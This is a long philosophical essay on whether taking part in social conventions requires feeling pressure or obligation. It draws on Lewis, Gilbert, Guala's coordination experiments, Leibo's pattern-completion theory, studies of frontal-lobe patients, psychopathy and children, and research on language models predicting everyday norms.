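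These drivers have what Margaret Gilbert calls "plain" expectations, which concern what other people will do rather than what they ought to do. Game theorists still describe conventions this way, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) identifies them with the Nash equilibria of a coordination game. A customer follows such a convention if she goes to the left end of the counter because she expects the others to be there and would rather join them than stand alone. She need not think anybody ought to stand there. If following a convention requires only this, premise 2 of the argument against language models is false, because people can take part without anticipating sanctions or feeling pressure.

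Lewis nevertheless wrote that conventions may be "a species of norms". He argued that people generally presume one ought, other things being equal, to do what others prefer, especially when they reasonably expect it. Conforming to a convention satisfies others' preferences as well as one's own, which gives two presumptive reasons to conform. People who disapprove of a breach, as Lewis expected they would, do so for the same reasons.

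Guala points out that both reasons for following a convention, prudence and a general rule against harming people without cause, come from outside the convention. A customer who goes to the wrong end of the counter wastes her own time and confuses everyone else, and people could object to that without any special idea of what conventions require. Lewis's account doesn't automatically cover language models, though, because its participants have preferences and common knowledge, and a critic may deny that a model has either.

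### Gilbert on what people owe one another

Gilbert thinks these outside reasons are too weak. People who break a convention usually feel they should excuse themselves to the rest of the group, which she explains by a joint commitment. Each person openly shows that they are ready to follow the practice with the others, and together they form a "plural subject" with a commitment of its own. People can drop their personal commitments whenever they like, but this one belongs to the group, so no member can cancel it alone. Each member owes the others conformity and has the standing to demand it from them.

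To show that Lewis leaves something out, Gilbert imagines a community whose members regularly have tea at four. Everyone knows about the practice, but nobody thinks it mandatory. When Sally invites Charles for five o'clock, he may be a little surprised, but he does not think it improper. Gilbert suggests that we would not call this a convention. Guala is unsure, and doubts that ordinary usage settles the matter. He also doubts that Lewis was mainly trying to capture ordinary usage, since Lewis wrote that "what I call convention is an important phenomenon under any name". Whatever we call the practice, a visitor could learn it, rely on it and join in without any sense of obligation.

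The political philosopher Laura Valentini criticizes appeals to joint commitment in *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023). If she pushed into a queue and someone ahead told her she had violated their joint commitment, she would reply that she had no idea what commitment they meant. She adds that visitors to a foreign country often have a duty to respect local norms, though they have joined no commitment there. She accepts that joint commitments underlie some norms, but denies that they add any moral obligation. On her own account, a norm exists when people widely and publicly accept it, which means they believe that people ought to follow it and firmly intend it to serve as a general standard. She argues that others should usually respect such norms because they express commitments important to the people who hold them.

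The queue example works better against the idea that shoppers have made something like a contract than against the idea that membership matters. A customer in the line who tells a queue-jumper, "That isn't how we do it here," has a stronger claim to an answer than a passer-by with equally strong views about queues who shouts them through the door. A defender of Gilbert could keep this difference and drop the requirement that people declare their readiness. Strangers would then share a commitment just because each treats the others as entitled to criticise breaches. Most people pick up this attitude as they grow up, and it is close to what Hart called acceptance.

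Valentini disagrees with Lewis, because she thinks that social norms create obligations. But neither she nor Gilbert thinks an obligation is a feeling. A customer who owes it to the others to wait her turn still owes it to them even if she feels no embarrassment about pushing in. So if Gilbert is right, premise 2 is true only in the sense that participants have normative standing. Critics of language models would then have to show that a model cannot enter a joint commitment, which its lack of embarrassment would not establish.

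### An experiment with red and blue buttons

In *How history and convention create norms*, Guala and Mittone (2010) tested whether following a convention together makes people feel bound by it. Students at Exeter and Trento played in anonymous groups of three and could not communicate. In each round, every player chose Red or Blue on a screen. Each earned 10 tokens if all three matched and nothing otherwise. About two-thirds chose Red in the first round, probably because its button was on the left, and groups that had coordinated once nearly always kept coordinating.

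Before the tenth and last round, one player in each group learned that the payoffs had changed. If she kept to the group's colour, each of the three players would receive 200 tokens, worth about €6. If she switched, she would receive 300 and the others nothing. The others didn't know about the change, so she could count on them to follow the convention. They would find out what she had done only after the game ended. Switching was the prudent choice, but only 29 per cent of these players switched.

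These players may have disliked hurting other people. To measure that motive separately, the experimenters had other students play a single round. Two players chose a colour. The third saw their choices and then faced the same decision, between 200 tokens for everyone and 300 for herself alone. Without a shared history, 68 per cent of the third players switched.

Bicchieri's utility function gives a rough idea of the difference. Switching costs each of the others 200 tokens, so a player whose sensitivity to the norm is $k$ should keep to the group's colour when

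$$200>300-200k,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k>\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

On this reading, 32 per cent of players were sensitive enough to conform in the single round, compared with 71 per cent after nine rounds together.

The experimenters also found that players conformed about as often when a computer made their partners' choices, which suggests that they weren't returning a favour. Habit seemed an unlikely cause too, because in a related experiment with four tempting rounds, players switched about as often in the fourth as in the first. Guala concludes that repeated play gives a convention a normative force of its own, which Lewis's model does not include. He leaves open whether this force comes from a joint commitment or something else.

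This experiment is good evidence that a shared history makes people give up money to conform. It is weaker evidence that they feel obliged to, because the experimenters inferred the obligation from the choice. People may instead have conformed because nine rounds of earning money together made them fond of their partners. Comparing them with groups that had earned money together without settling on a convention would help test this. The tempting round was also no longer a coordination problem, since the player who switched gained at the others' expense, like someone pushing into a queue.

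A later laboratory study, *How norms emerge from conventions (and change)* (2022), measured the attitudes more directly by recording what participants thought people ought to do, what they believed others thought about this, and whether they approved of one another's behaviour. Even in a short session, conventions gained normative force and became harder to change, especially if they produced equal outcomes and the new incentives were only slightly different. So Lewis seems to have underestimated how quickly people come to treat a shared practice as binding. But the groups in the first experiment often matched colours within a few rounds, before they had much history that could make them feel bound. The sense of obligation seems to have grown out of the convention, so it is unlikely to be a condition for having a convention.

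### Precedent without expectations

The philosopher Ruth Millikan requires even less of a convention than Lewis did. In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, she gives what she calls natural conventions just two characteristics. They are patterns that people reproduce, and they spread partly through the weight of precedent, rather than because they work better than the alternatives. People decorate for Christmas in red and green because other people do, and a different history might have given them blue and orange. A joint that apprentice carpenters copy from others is not a convention if they copy it for its strength.

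A review in the online law journal Jotwell describes three surprising consequences of Millikan's view. A convention can exist even if most people don't comply with it. Its participants need no expectations of one another, and may not even know what it is for. It also doesn't set a rule for future conduct. Suppose one shop in ten starts its line on the left because an older shop did. For Millikan, this can be a convention although most shops do something else and nobody thinks any of them ought to change.

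By this standard, language models already take part in many conventions. A model answers "How do you do?" as English speakers do because of the texts it learned from, and it would answer differently if those texts had been different. Precedent also has weight, since a model is generally more likely to produce a phrase in some setting the more often people have used it there. A photocopier reproduces patterns too, but precedent has no weight in its case because it needs only one original.

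However, Millikan's account makes taking part in a convention so easy that doing so isn't evidence of understanding. Someone who says "Bless you" after a sneeze, with no idea why people say it, follows the convention as well as anyone. The account therefore helps to refute premise 2, but gives little support to the claim that models understand the point of the conventions they reproduce.

### What a person such as I does

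Leibo and colleagues use Millikan's idea of precedent in a theory of how people decide what is appropriate. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version and contrasts it with rational-choice accounts such as Lewis's. They model a person as an actor playing the part of that person. The actor predicts what the person would do, and the prediction becomes the action. To make the prediction, she works out what situation she is in and who she is, and then asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

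Suppose a customer walks into the shop with the counter.

1. She makes an observation, $o$: six people are standing in a line at the left end.
2. Her memory, $m$, supplies relevant events. She waited at that end last week, and a man who went straight to the front got a sharp word.
3. A pattern-completion network, $p$, which the theory treats as a language model, answers her questions in turn. This is a shop with a queue, and she is an ordinary customer.
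4. The network completes the final question with "she goes to the back", and she goes there.

If $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(K)}$ are the memories and answers that she collects on the way, each new answer and the final action $a$ are likely continuations of what came before:

$$z^{(k)}\sim p(\cdot\mid o,z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(k-1)}),\qquad a\sim p(\cdot\mid o,z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(K)}).$$

She never compares payoffs. People can, but according to the theory, weighing consequences is just another learned routine, one that economists and managers, for example, expect of one another.

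The theory defines a convention by asking what would happen if someone edited her memory. Let $a$ be going to the left end and $a'$ going to the right, and let $m_f$ be her memory after an editor has replaced a fraction $f$ of the relevant precedents for $a$ with precedents for $a'$. She is sensitive to convention if

$$p(a\mid o,m_1)<p(a\mid o,m),\qquad p(a\mid o,m_1)<p(a'\mid o,m_1),$$

and if $p(a'\mid o,m_f)$ rises as $f$ rises. In words, if she remembered only lines on the right, she would be less likely to go left than she is now, and more likely to go right than left. The more such lines she remembered, the likelier she would be to go right. Nobody can edit a shopper's memory, but experimenters can change the precedents around her. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and others in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded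 about a quarter of the group.

A queue also needs several people to play their parts, so the theory's probability for the whole queue is the product of the individual probabilities. If each of ten customers does the expected thing with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten do so is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. At 0.99 each, it is about 90 per cent. Individuals therefore have to be considerably more reliable than the pattern they produce.

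Sanctions work through memory as well. A sanction is a word or act that conveys approval or disapproval, and a person is sensitive to it if remembering it changes what she is likely to do. When $s$ is disapproval of an act $b$, such as pushing in,

$$p(b\mid o,\;m\text{ with }s\text{ added})<p(b\mid o,m).$$

The sharp word has this effect on the customer even though it was aimed at the man, and hearing about it from a friend would have the same effect. Precedent also determines which signals count as disapproval. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada. She misunderstood repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions. Briggs presumably had the usual human feelings about disapproval, but she did not recognise it in the warnings.

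On this view, choosing one act over another in a given context is normative when at least one convention of "generic" scope encourages the chosen act or discourages the alternative. A convention has generic scope when people reproduce it across a large group of mostly strangers. Waiting one's turn in line is normative because strangers predictably scold people who push in. Starting the line on the left is only a convention, unless strangers generally also come to scold people for starting it on the right.

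### Why the gap would be one of degree

All these definitions concern memories, signals and changes in probability. A language model that runs as an agent and keeps a record of past events can satisfy them. Its developers can carry out the memory test literally, by rewriting the record and seeing whether the agent joins the other end of the line. The definitions don't require feelings. Leibo and colleagues allow that a "sense of should", a kind of anxiety about violating other people's expectations, may motivate people to comply, but they would represent it as one more of the items that the network completes. People and models would then differ in how many precedents they have absorbed, which signals they recognise and how strong their habits are.

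The theory treats even this firmness as a matter of degree. Once someone has followed a norm often enough, it is stored in the network's weights and argument has little effect on it, whereas a norm held only in memory works only when she recalls it. Leibo and colleagues compare this with the finding that retraining a model changes its behaviour more robustly than prompting does. On this view, an agent that queues until one line of new instructions tells it to stop would hold the norm only in memory, as a visitor might in her first week abroad.

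However, the theory doesn't treat every difference as a matter of degree. The longer paper accepts that machines can converse, but says that whether they belong to a political community depends partly on whether people recognise them as members. A model can't gain this normative standing, however many precedents it has in memory.

### Whether a breach is wrong or only unusual

Buying eleven identical loaves and jumping the queue are both improbable, but most people would say that only the queue-jumper did something wrong. The theory can draw this distinction because strangers have a settled practice of scolding queue-jumpers but not people who buy bread. It is less clear what makes the scolding a form of disapproval. Leibo and colleagues define a sanction as any socially caused information that reverses which of two acts is more probable. Suppose a customer is heading for the left end when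 somebody calls out that the floor there is wet, so she goes right. Under a literal reading of this definition, the warning is a sanction.

They could reply that a sanction must convey disapproval, while the warning only reports a hazard. But then the theory relies on the idea of disapproval, which the change in probability doesn't explain. Hart's explanation was that people who criticise a breach treat the breach as their reason and think the criticism justified. The theory can reconstruct some of this, because people also approve or disapprove of scolding. Someone who shouts at a man for going to the front when he is about to faint will get angry looks herself. A justified criticism would be one that the group does not criticise in turn.

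People may also keep up a practice without agreeing on a reason for it. Leibo and colleagues cite research on Jain worshippers in India who place a flower on an idol. Some said they did it to become pure like the flower, and some said the scent made worship more pleasant. Others said it meant nothing and was just what Jain worshippers do. This supports the theory's claim that following a practice and justifying it are separate tasks.

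The theory has more trouble with someone who condemns a practice that everyone else approves of. Imagine a town where shops serve rich customers first and people scold anyone who objects. If being wrong only means attracting conventional disapproval, a woman who calls the practice wrong is mistaken until enough people join her. The theory can explain how she might win them over, but not how she could have been right from the start. This problem is much more serious for norms that can have victims than for pure conventions, since a whole town can hardly be mistaken about where a queue starts.

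The pattern-completion theory includes sanctions in its definition of a norm, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, so the claim that norms depend on sanctions is true by definition and not a discovery. Bicchieri allows for unenforced norms, but on the pattern-completion theory a rule that nobody's approval or disapproval supported would not be a norm, however strongly people privately believed in it.

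### Whether the theory assumes what is in dispute

This theory isn't evidence that people are like language models, because it assumes that they are. Leibo and colleagues argue that it is useful, and also simpler than its rivals. Rational-choice theories need a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function that the modeller must specify. Pattern completion needs only one mechanism, and can also explain how people come to have their preferences. But that mechanism is a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Much of what a rational-choice theorist would write into a utility function is already in its weights, so the theory is less simple than it looks.

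Leibo and colleagues also cite evidence from neuroscience. In one study, a language model predicted most of the explainable variation in activity in the brain's language network while people understood sentences. In another, listeners' brains anticipated the next word. These findings make it quite plausible that people and models process language in partly similar ways. They don't show that a customer decides whether to push in by the same process, or that nothing else in her brain affects the decision.

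Varying the number of rounds in the experiment with red and blue buttons could be a better test of the two explanations. If pattern completion is right, each round adds a precedent, so players should be harder to tempt after fifty rounds than after nine. If they are keeping a joint commitment, the number of rounds should matter much less once the group has settled on a colour. Guala's evidence against habit doesn't count against pattern completion, because a player who resists one temptation gives herself a precedent for resisting the next.

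Such an experiment would still involve people who grew up among other people. Leibo and colleagues say that their approach explains less about how culture first arose, or how individuals develop before they acquire it. Felt pressure may matter most in those cases. A language model learns from precedents set by people who blushed, took offence and held grudges. The theory makes it believable that someone without such feelings could keep to an established queue, but it doesn't show that a whole population without them would ever have started one.

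## Evidence from people on knowing a rule and feeling bound by it

If understanding a convention requires feeling some pressure to follow it, people who lack that feeling should also lack the understanding. Some evidence on this comes from two groups. Neurologists have examined people whose feelings faded after brain damage, and psychologists have tested offenders who seem never to have felt much guilt.

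People might need to feel bound by conventions to learn them, or to understand them once learned. An adult who loses this feeling but keeps the knowledge shows that understanding can survive without it, though he may have needed it to learn the conventions as a child. Only someone who learned the conventions without ever having the feeling could show that learning doesn't require it.

### A man who kept the knowledge and lost the feeling

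Antonio Damasio's *A Modern Phineas Gage* (1994), a chapter of *Descartes' Error*, describes a patient known in research papers as EVR. He was in his thirties, with a family and a good job in business, when doctors found a tumour the size of a small orange pressing on his frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed the tumour and the tissue it had damaged, which was mostly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the lobes.

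EVR's IQ stayed in the superior range, but he lost one job after another, ignored his friends' warnings about a disreputable business partner, went bankrupt and divorced twice. He could spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's papers by date or by size. He described all this so calmly that Damasio thought he suffered more from hearing the story than EVR did from telling it. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, EVR said that subjects which used to stir him no longer did, a condition Damasio sums up as "to know but not to feel".

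Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver used five tests to find out whether EVR had forgotten the rules he neglected. Saver and Damasio published the results in 1991.

| What EVR had to do | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| suggest ways out of four awkward situations | someone has broken a spouse's flowerpot and wants to avoid a row | as many relevant ideas as the control group |
| continue four stories in which someone is tempted to break a convention | a bank teller hands over too much money | mentioned consequences more often than the control group |
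| explain how people in ten stories reached a social goal | a newcomer makes friends in the neighbourhood | no deficit |
| choose the likeliest outcome of 30 cartoon scenes, from three options each | an encounter between two people | no different from the control group |
| resolve a moral dilemma and justify the answer | a man could steal a drug to save his dying wife | between stages 4 and 5 on a five-stage scale |

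The last result was excellent, since only about 11 per cent of middle-class American men reach stage 5 by the age of 36.

A single person who understands conventions without feeling their pressure would refute the claim that nobody can. EVR seems to have the knowledge, at least as far as talking and predicting go. The evidence that he lacked the feeling is less direct, because he still lost his temper occasionally and no test measured whether pushing into a queue would have embarrassed him. The case therefore shows that understanding can survive a severe, though perhaps not total, loss of emotion.

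Damasio also pointed out that the tests were far from ordinary life. Only the moral dilemma required a choice. Nobody reacted to EVR's suggestions, whereas a real spouse would have answered back and forced him to think again. Almost everything happened in words. At the end of one session, after listing many sensible options, EVR added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

EVR seems to have had difficulty making choices in general. He had the same trouble with sorting papers, and no social convention settles whether to sort by date or by size. So although a critic could take that remark as proof that he didn't understand the social situations, it may only reflect this general difficulty. Damasio also found him respectful and diplomatic, with a wit more socially acceptable than that of some people Damasio knew. EVR apparently went on following many everyday conventions with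 very little emotion, which is a problem for the view that taking part in them requires felt pressure.

Other patients with frontal damage behaved much worse than EVR. In 1932 the neurologist Brickner studied a New York stockbroker who had been modest and polite before he developed a similar tumour. After his operation he boasted about his sexual prowess and made cruel remarks about his wife, without any sign of embarrassment. His surgeon had removed more tissue than EVR lost, so the difference in manners may have had several causes.

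### Reading a frown

Verbal tests are a poor way to measure whether someone can pick up an unwritten rule. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared how well 20 patients with ventromedial damage, 9 patients with damage to another part of the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers interpreted nonverbal expressions of emotion. Only the patients with ventromedial damage did worse than the volunteers.

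The researchers called this a deficit in social knowledge. Someone with this kind of damage might explain queues perfectly but still be slow to learn from a frown that a particular shop uses numbered tickets. The damage could weaken emotion and the reading of faces separately, so the missing feeling may not cause the deficit. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review, concludes that the exact mechanisms behind such patients' social deficits remain unclear.

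EVR had also had decades to learn the rules before his tumour. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* notes that he had followed socially acceptable patterns of behaviour for most of his life. He grew up among people who sanctioned him, and presumably it hurt when they did, so his case can't show that a person could learn conventions without feeling.

The evidence from people with very early brain damage is scarce, but if anything it suggests that feeling does matter for learning. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Like EVR, both had normal basic cognitive abilities and severely impaired social behaviour. Unlike him, they also reasoned badly about social and moral questions, and the researchers suggested that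 the damage had stopped them from learning complex conventions.

However, this evidence comes from only two patients, who lacked feeling and were also insensitive to the future consequences of their actions. A child who doesn't connect what she did with a later reproach will learn little from the reproach, even if it upsets her.

### Rules that a teacher can change

People with psychopathy might provide a better test of whether learning requires feeling, because their emotional deficits often seem to go back to childhood. Much of the debate about what they know turns on a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel wanted to show that even young children separate moral rules from conventional ones. An experimenter tells a child about somebody who breaks a rule,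 perhaps by pushing another child off a swing or by wearing pyjamas to school, and then asks questions such as these:

1. Was it wrong?
2. Would it still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?
4. Why was it wrong?

If the child says the act would be wrong whatever the head teacher said, and wrong elsewhere too, Turiel classifies her judgement as moral. Children usually justify such judgements by mentioning the harm done. If she thinks the head teacher could permit the act, and that other schools may have other rules, he classifies it as conventional. Most children draw the distinction by age four. Turiel uses "conventional" more loosely than Lewis did, since it covers a ban on chewing gum in class, but his second and third questions do test whether a child sees that a rule could have been different.

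The philosopher Shaun Nichols noticed that children pass this test about three years before they understand complex emotions such as guilt. That is a problem for theories that define a wrong act as one it makes sense to feel guilty about. It is weaker evidence about felt pressure, because a child may well feel guilty long before she can explain what guilt is.

The test has its own weaknesses. Moral examples are usually more serious than conventional ones, and when Fitton and Dowker chose examples that children considered equally serious, the children stopped distinguishing the moral ones from the conventional ones. Moral rules also don't always have the features that Turiel expected to occur together. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, observes that pinching someone hurts them but is probably less seriously wrong than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour.

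### Ten offenders and then a hundred and nine

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of Turiel's test to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders, all in custody on charges of murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopathic offenders answered much as other adults do. The psychopathic offenders gave the same kind of answer about moral and conventional rules. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't really grasp what makes an act morally wrong, so hurting someone seems no worse to them than jumping a queue. Some argued that psychopaths should not be held responsible for their crimes.

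The psychopaths in Blair's study tended to say that even conventional breaches would be wrong whatever anybody permitted. This fits badly with the interpretation that they saw every rule as a mere convention, because they should then have said that hitting someone was acceptable whenever an authority allowed it. Taken at face value, their answers show a mistake about conventions, which they treated as if nobody could change them. Blair suspected that they wanted to look reformed in the hope of early release. That is plausible, but if so, their answers show how they wanted to be seen and may be poor evidence of what they knew.

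Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove prisoners' incentive to condemn everything in order to make a good impression. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. They told the offenders that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to say which. IQ and some of the traits that make up psychopathy predicted how well the offenders did, but total psychopathy scores did not. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

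Levy objects that Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked offenders what most people would think, while Blair had asked for their own view. An anthropologist can report what most people in a culture would think even if she rejects their morality. The offenders also knew that exactly half the acts belonged in each category, which made the sorting easier. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, as one might expect if they were working out how other people use moral words. He also notes that offenders with stronger emotional symptoms of psychopathy did somewhat worse.

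Levy's objection matters a great deal if the question is whether psychopaths believe that harming people is wrong, but it makes the result more useful as evidence about conventions. Predicting which rules other people think an authority could change is a form of detached understanding, like that of the Catholic who advises his friend on Rabbinical law. Levy himself says that the psychopath "knows the rules". If his objection is right, people with little guilt can acquire this understanding, and the intelligent ones acquire it fairly well.

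Studies that separate people's own moral standards from their knowledge of society's have had mixed results. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which some online participants said whether they found an act acceptable, while others said whether society would. Both personal standards and knowledge of society's standards seemed to influence how people with more psychopathic traits responded to moral dilemmas. In an experiment reported in *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, 32 people rated how wrong various acts were, and their ratings were not significantly associated with psychopathic traits. With so few people, the experiment could have detected only a fairly strong association. A 2013 review by Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong found that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgement are subtle, much more so than their behaviour would suggest.

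This is some evidence that people can learn rules without much guilt, but it doesn't show that they can learn them without feeling anything. Guilt is only one form of felt pressure. Psychopathic offenders have often been punished, including with prison, and they may dislike punishment as much as Holmes's bad man does. Those with stronger emotional symptoms of psychopathy did worse, which is consistent with the view that feeling makes rules easier to learn, even for people who can learn them without it.

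Some of the philosophers whom Levy discusses also argue, much as Lewis did, that conventions usually have a moral rule behind them, since a breach can spoil other people's plans and upset them. In their view, someone who doesn't see why upsetting people matters might know every rule of queuing and still not understand why anyone cares about it. This is where feeling is most likely to affect understanding. Turiel's questions hardly test it, because someone can correctly say that a rule protects other people's plans without caring about those people.

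### Children who correct a puppet

Young children adopt new rules quickly enough for experimenters to observe the process. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, invented games that the children could not have known. In one, called "daxing", an adult used a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as an accident. After the child took a turn, a puppet called Max said he was going to dax too, and tipped the board.

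Each child also saw comparison tasks in which the adult presented both actions as equally good and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. Max made the same movements, but in these tasks they were not a mistake. A child who simply preferred the bat should have objected in both kinds of task.

The researchers tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. They counted explicitly normative protests, such as "It does not go like this!", separately from plain commands, such as "Take the stick!" The three-year-olds made significantly more normative protests when Max had made a mistake ($t(23)=3.32$, $p<0.01$), but the two-year-olds did not ($p=0.26$). When commands were counted too, children protested more at mistakes, with no significant difference between the age groups.

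A second experiment, with another 24 three-year-olds, tested a rule closer to an institutional one. The children first used some blocks to build, then learned a game in which one of the blocks served as a die. Max then built with the blocks, after saying either that he would join the game or that he would rather build. The children protested much more when he had said he would join the game ($t(23)=4.73$ for normative protests alone). He did the same thing with the blocks in both cases, so the children must have understood that his announcement made the game's rules apply to him. Two-year-olds playing a simpler version also protested more at the mistakes, but none of their protests used normative words.

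These children held someone else to a rule within minutes of learning it, which is part of what Hart meant by acceptance. Apparently nobody had told them off for breaking it. The experiments therefore count against the idea that a learner must be sanctioned for breaking a particular rule before she can understand it. They don't show that feeling is unnecessary for learning, since the researchers didn't measure feeling, and three-year-olds have already been corrected a good deal at home.

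Rakoczy and colleagues caution that some children who kept quiet may have been shy. How often children intervened when Max made practical mistakes in a warm-up accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how often they protested later ($0.46^2\approx 0.21$). Rakoczy and colleagues add that young children may grasp that a game has a correct way to play without realising that it could have had a different one. If so, children follow conventions before they understand that conventions are arbitrary, the feature that Lewis's fifth clause describes. Games may also be easier to understand than property or promises, they note, because a child can learn a game without knowing much about the rest of social life.

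Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, examine how much the method can reveal. A child may protest because Max has spoiled the game, and then her protest is weak evidence of whether she would recognise an obligation to wait her turn. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) draw a stronger conclusion from the wider research. They argue that children who criticise a third party's mistake must see the rule as applying to anyone who plays, because the mistake does not harm the children themselves. That is probably right about games, since spoiling the fun hardly explains why an announcement from Max makes so much difference.

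### Pointless steps and what they cost

Children also copy actions that serve no purpose. If an adult taps a box before opening it, many children will tap it too, even though the box opens without it. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe several explanations for it. Children may think the tap helps to open the box. They may want to be like the adult or to please her. Or they may think the tap is part of how one ought to open the box, so that anybody who leaves it out has made a mistake. The same researchers had earlier found support for this last explanation. Children who had seen a pointless action often protested when a puppet left it out.

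*Rational over-imitation* (Keupp, Bancken and colleagues, 2016) found that preschool children were less inclined to copy a pointless action when it had a material cost. A child who believed that the action was necessary would have had a reason to copy it anyway, so this result is evidence against the first explanation. It fits a child who sees the action as a convention and weighs it against other things she wants, much as a customer with a moderate value of Bicchieri's sensitivity $k$ stops following a norm when it requires giving up too much.

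In an experiment by Zhao (2023), children could collect marshmallows but also saw an adult stack materials into a tower. When the adult made building a tower the explicit goal, children copied the necessary actions even though they gave up a significant part of their reward by doing so. Their understanding of the activity's purpose seems to have mattered as much as the lost reward.

None of these choices shows whether a child felt pressure to copy. A child who leaves out a tap that would put her at a disadvantage may or may not feel guilty, and an experimenter would see the same behaviour either way. Tests of whether language models copy pointless behaviour would have the same problem.

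### The pressure to carry on together

Two neighbours are carrying a ladder down the street when one of them remembers that he is late for lunch. He will probably keep carrying it until they arrive, though neither of them promised anything. Psychologists call what keeps him going a sense of commitment, and it is the closest thing in this research to felt pressure.

John Michael, Luca Tummolini and others argue in *I Know I Should* (2025), by Leibo, Levine and colleagues, that joint action produces this sense by itself. To carry the ladder, each neighbour has to adjust his steps to what he expects the other to do. His adjustments make those expectations obvious to both of them. Each then wants to avoid disappointing the other, so he keeps going even when he would prefer to stop. The researchers say a range of experiments supports their view that joint action makes people more motivated to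 persist, and they think the same process may give rise to social norms.

This may explain why some players in Guala and Mittone's experiment kept to their group's colour when switching would have paid better. On this account, the neighbour first works out what the other man expects of him, and the pressure to comply comes afterwards. He can't need the pressure to understand the expectation, because the expectation produces the pressure. A strong sense of commitment is therefore compatible with understanding coming first. It may be a better explanation of why people keep to a convention than of how they know one.

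Persistence is also an imperfect measure of feeling, because the neighbour, like the players in that experiment, may just be fond of his partner. Tummolini and two colleagues reported in 2015 that people comply with norms even when nobody is watching, if they think others' expectations are legitimate. Fear of sanctions therefore probably doesn't explain all such compliance, but people can consider an expectation legitimate without feeling anxious about it.

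A better argument for the importance of feeling concerns learning. Jordan Theriault, a psychologist who contributed to the same work, notes that people constantly control one another, as when someone asks for the salt and gets it. He and his colleagues propose that to control others well, people must also let others control them. When a person sets aside her own goals for a while, she settles into a predictable pattern with someone else, which allows her to learn about him and influence him. If they are right, someone who was never moved by other people's wishes would find it harder to learn what they wanted. However, Theriault offers this as a computational model, and the model requires only a readiness to give way. A newcomer who steps back whenever somebody frowns will learn where the queue starts, even if the frown doesn't embarrass her.

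## Evidence from language models on predicting, learning and forming norms

Psychologists can hardly show by experiment whether anyone could learn conventions without felt pressure, because everyone they test grew up among people whose reactions could hurt them. Language models may offer a better test. They learn about disapproval from what people have written about it, and those who deny that models understand conventions usually also deny that models can be embarrassed. How well models handle norms is therefore some evidence of what anyone could learn from descriptions alone.

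Language models' failures are harder to interpret than their successes. A model may fail because reading about queues doesn't teach what standing in one does, but it may also fail because it is small, because the prompt left something out, or because the norm isn't in its training text. A model can learn from text that people shouldn't push in, but not that customers at one particular café queue in a zigzag if nobody has written about it.

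### What people find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. A group of 555 Americans had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the averages and were off by 0.68 points on average. No participant's own ratings came as close to the averages. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 96 per cent of participants.

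The comparison with individuals favors the models, because the models predicted the average while the participants gave their own opinions. A woman who sees nothing wrong with phone calls on buses scores lower for that opinion, even if she knows that most passengers disagree. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that such ratings mostly report a shared standard. That is probably true of fighting in church, but less so of chewing gum in class. The models' match with the averages is impressive whether or not this argument holds.

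Some of the mistakes look like those of someone who has read about places but never visited them. People rated reading in church 6.4, perhaps because they thought of hymn books, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. All four models judged mumbling at the cinema too harshly, though it is the considerate way to talk there. The models also tended to err in the same direction, which leads Strimling and colleagues to suspect a limit to what can be learned from text. But GPT-4.5's largest error, about waving to a friend in one's own room, almost disappeared in Claude Sonnet 4 and shrank from 4.7 points to about one in the other two models. A lack of lived experience didn't cause that error, since the later models had no more of it than GPT-4.5.

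Conventions differ between societies, so a learner who knows only American ones is missing many others. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all made societies look too similar, with less than half the spread found in the survey. They were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

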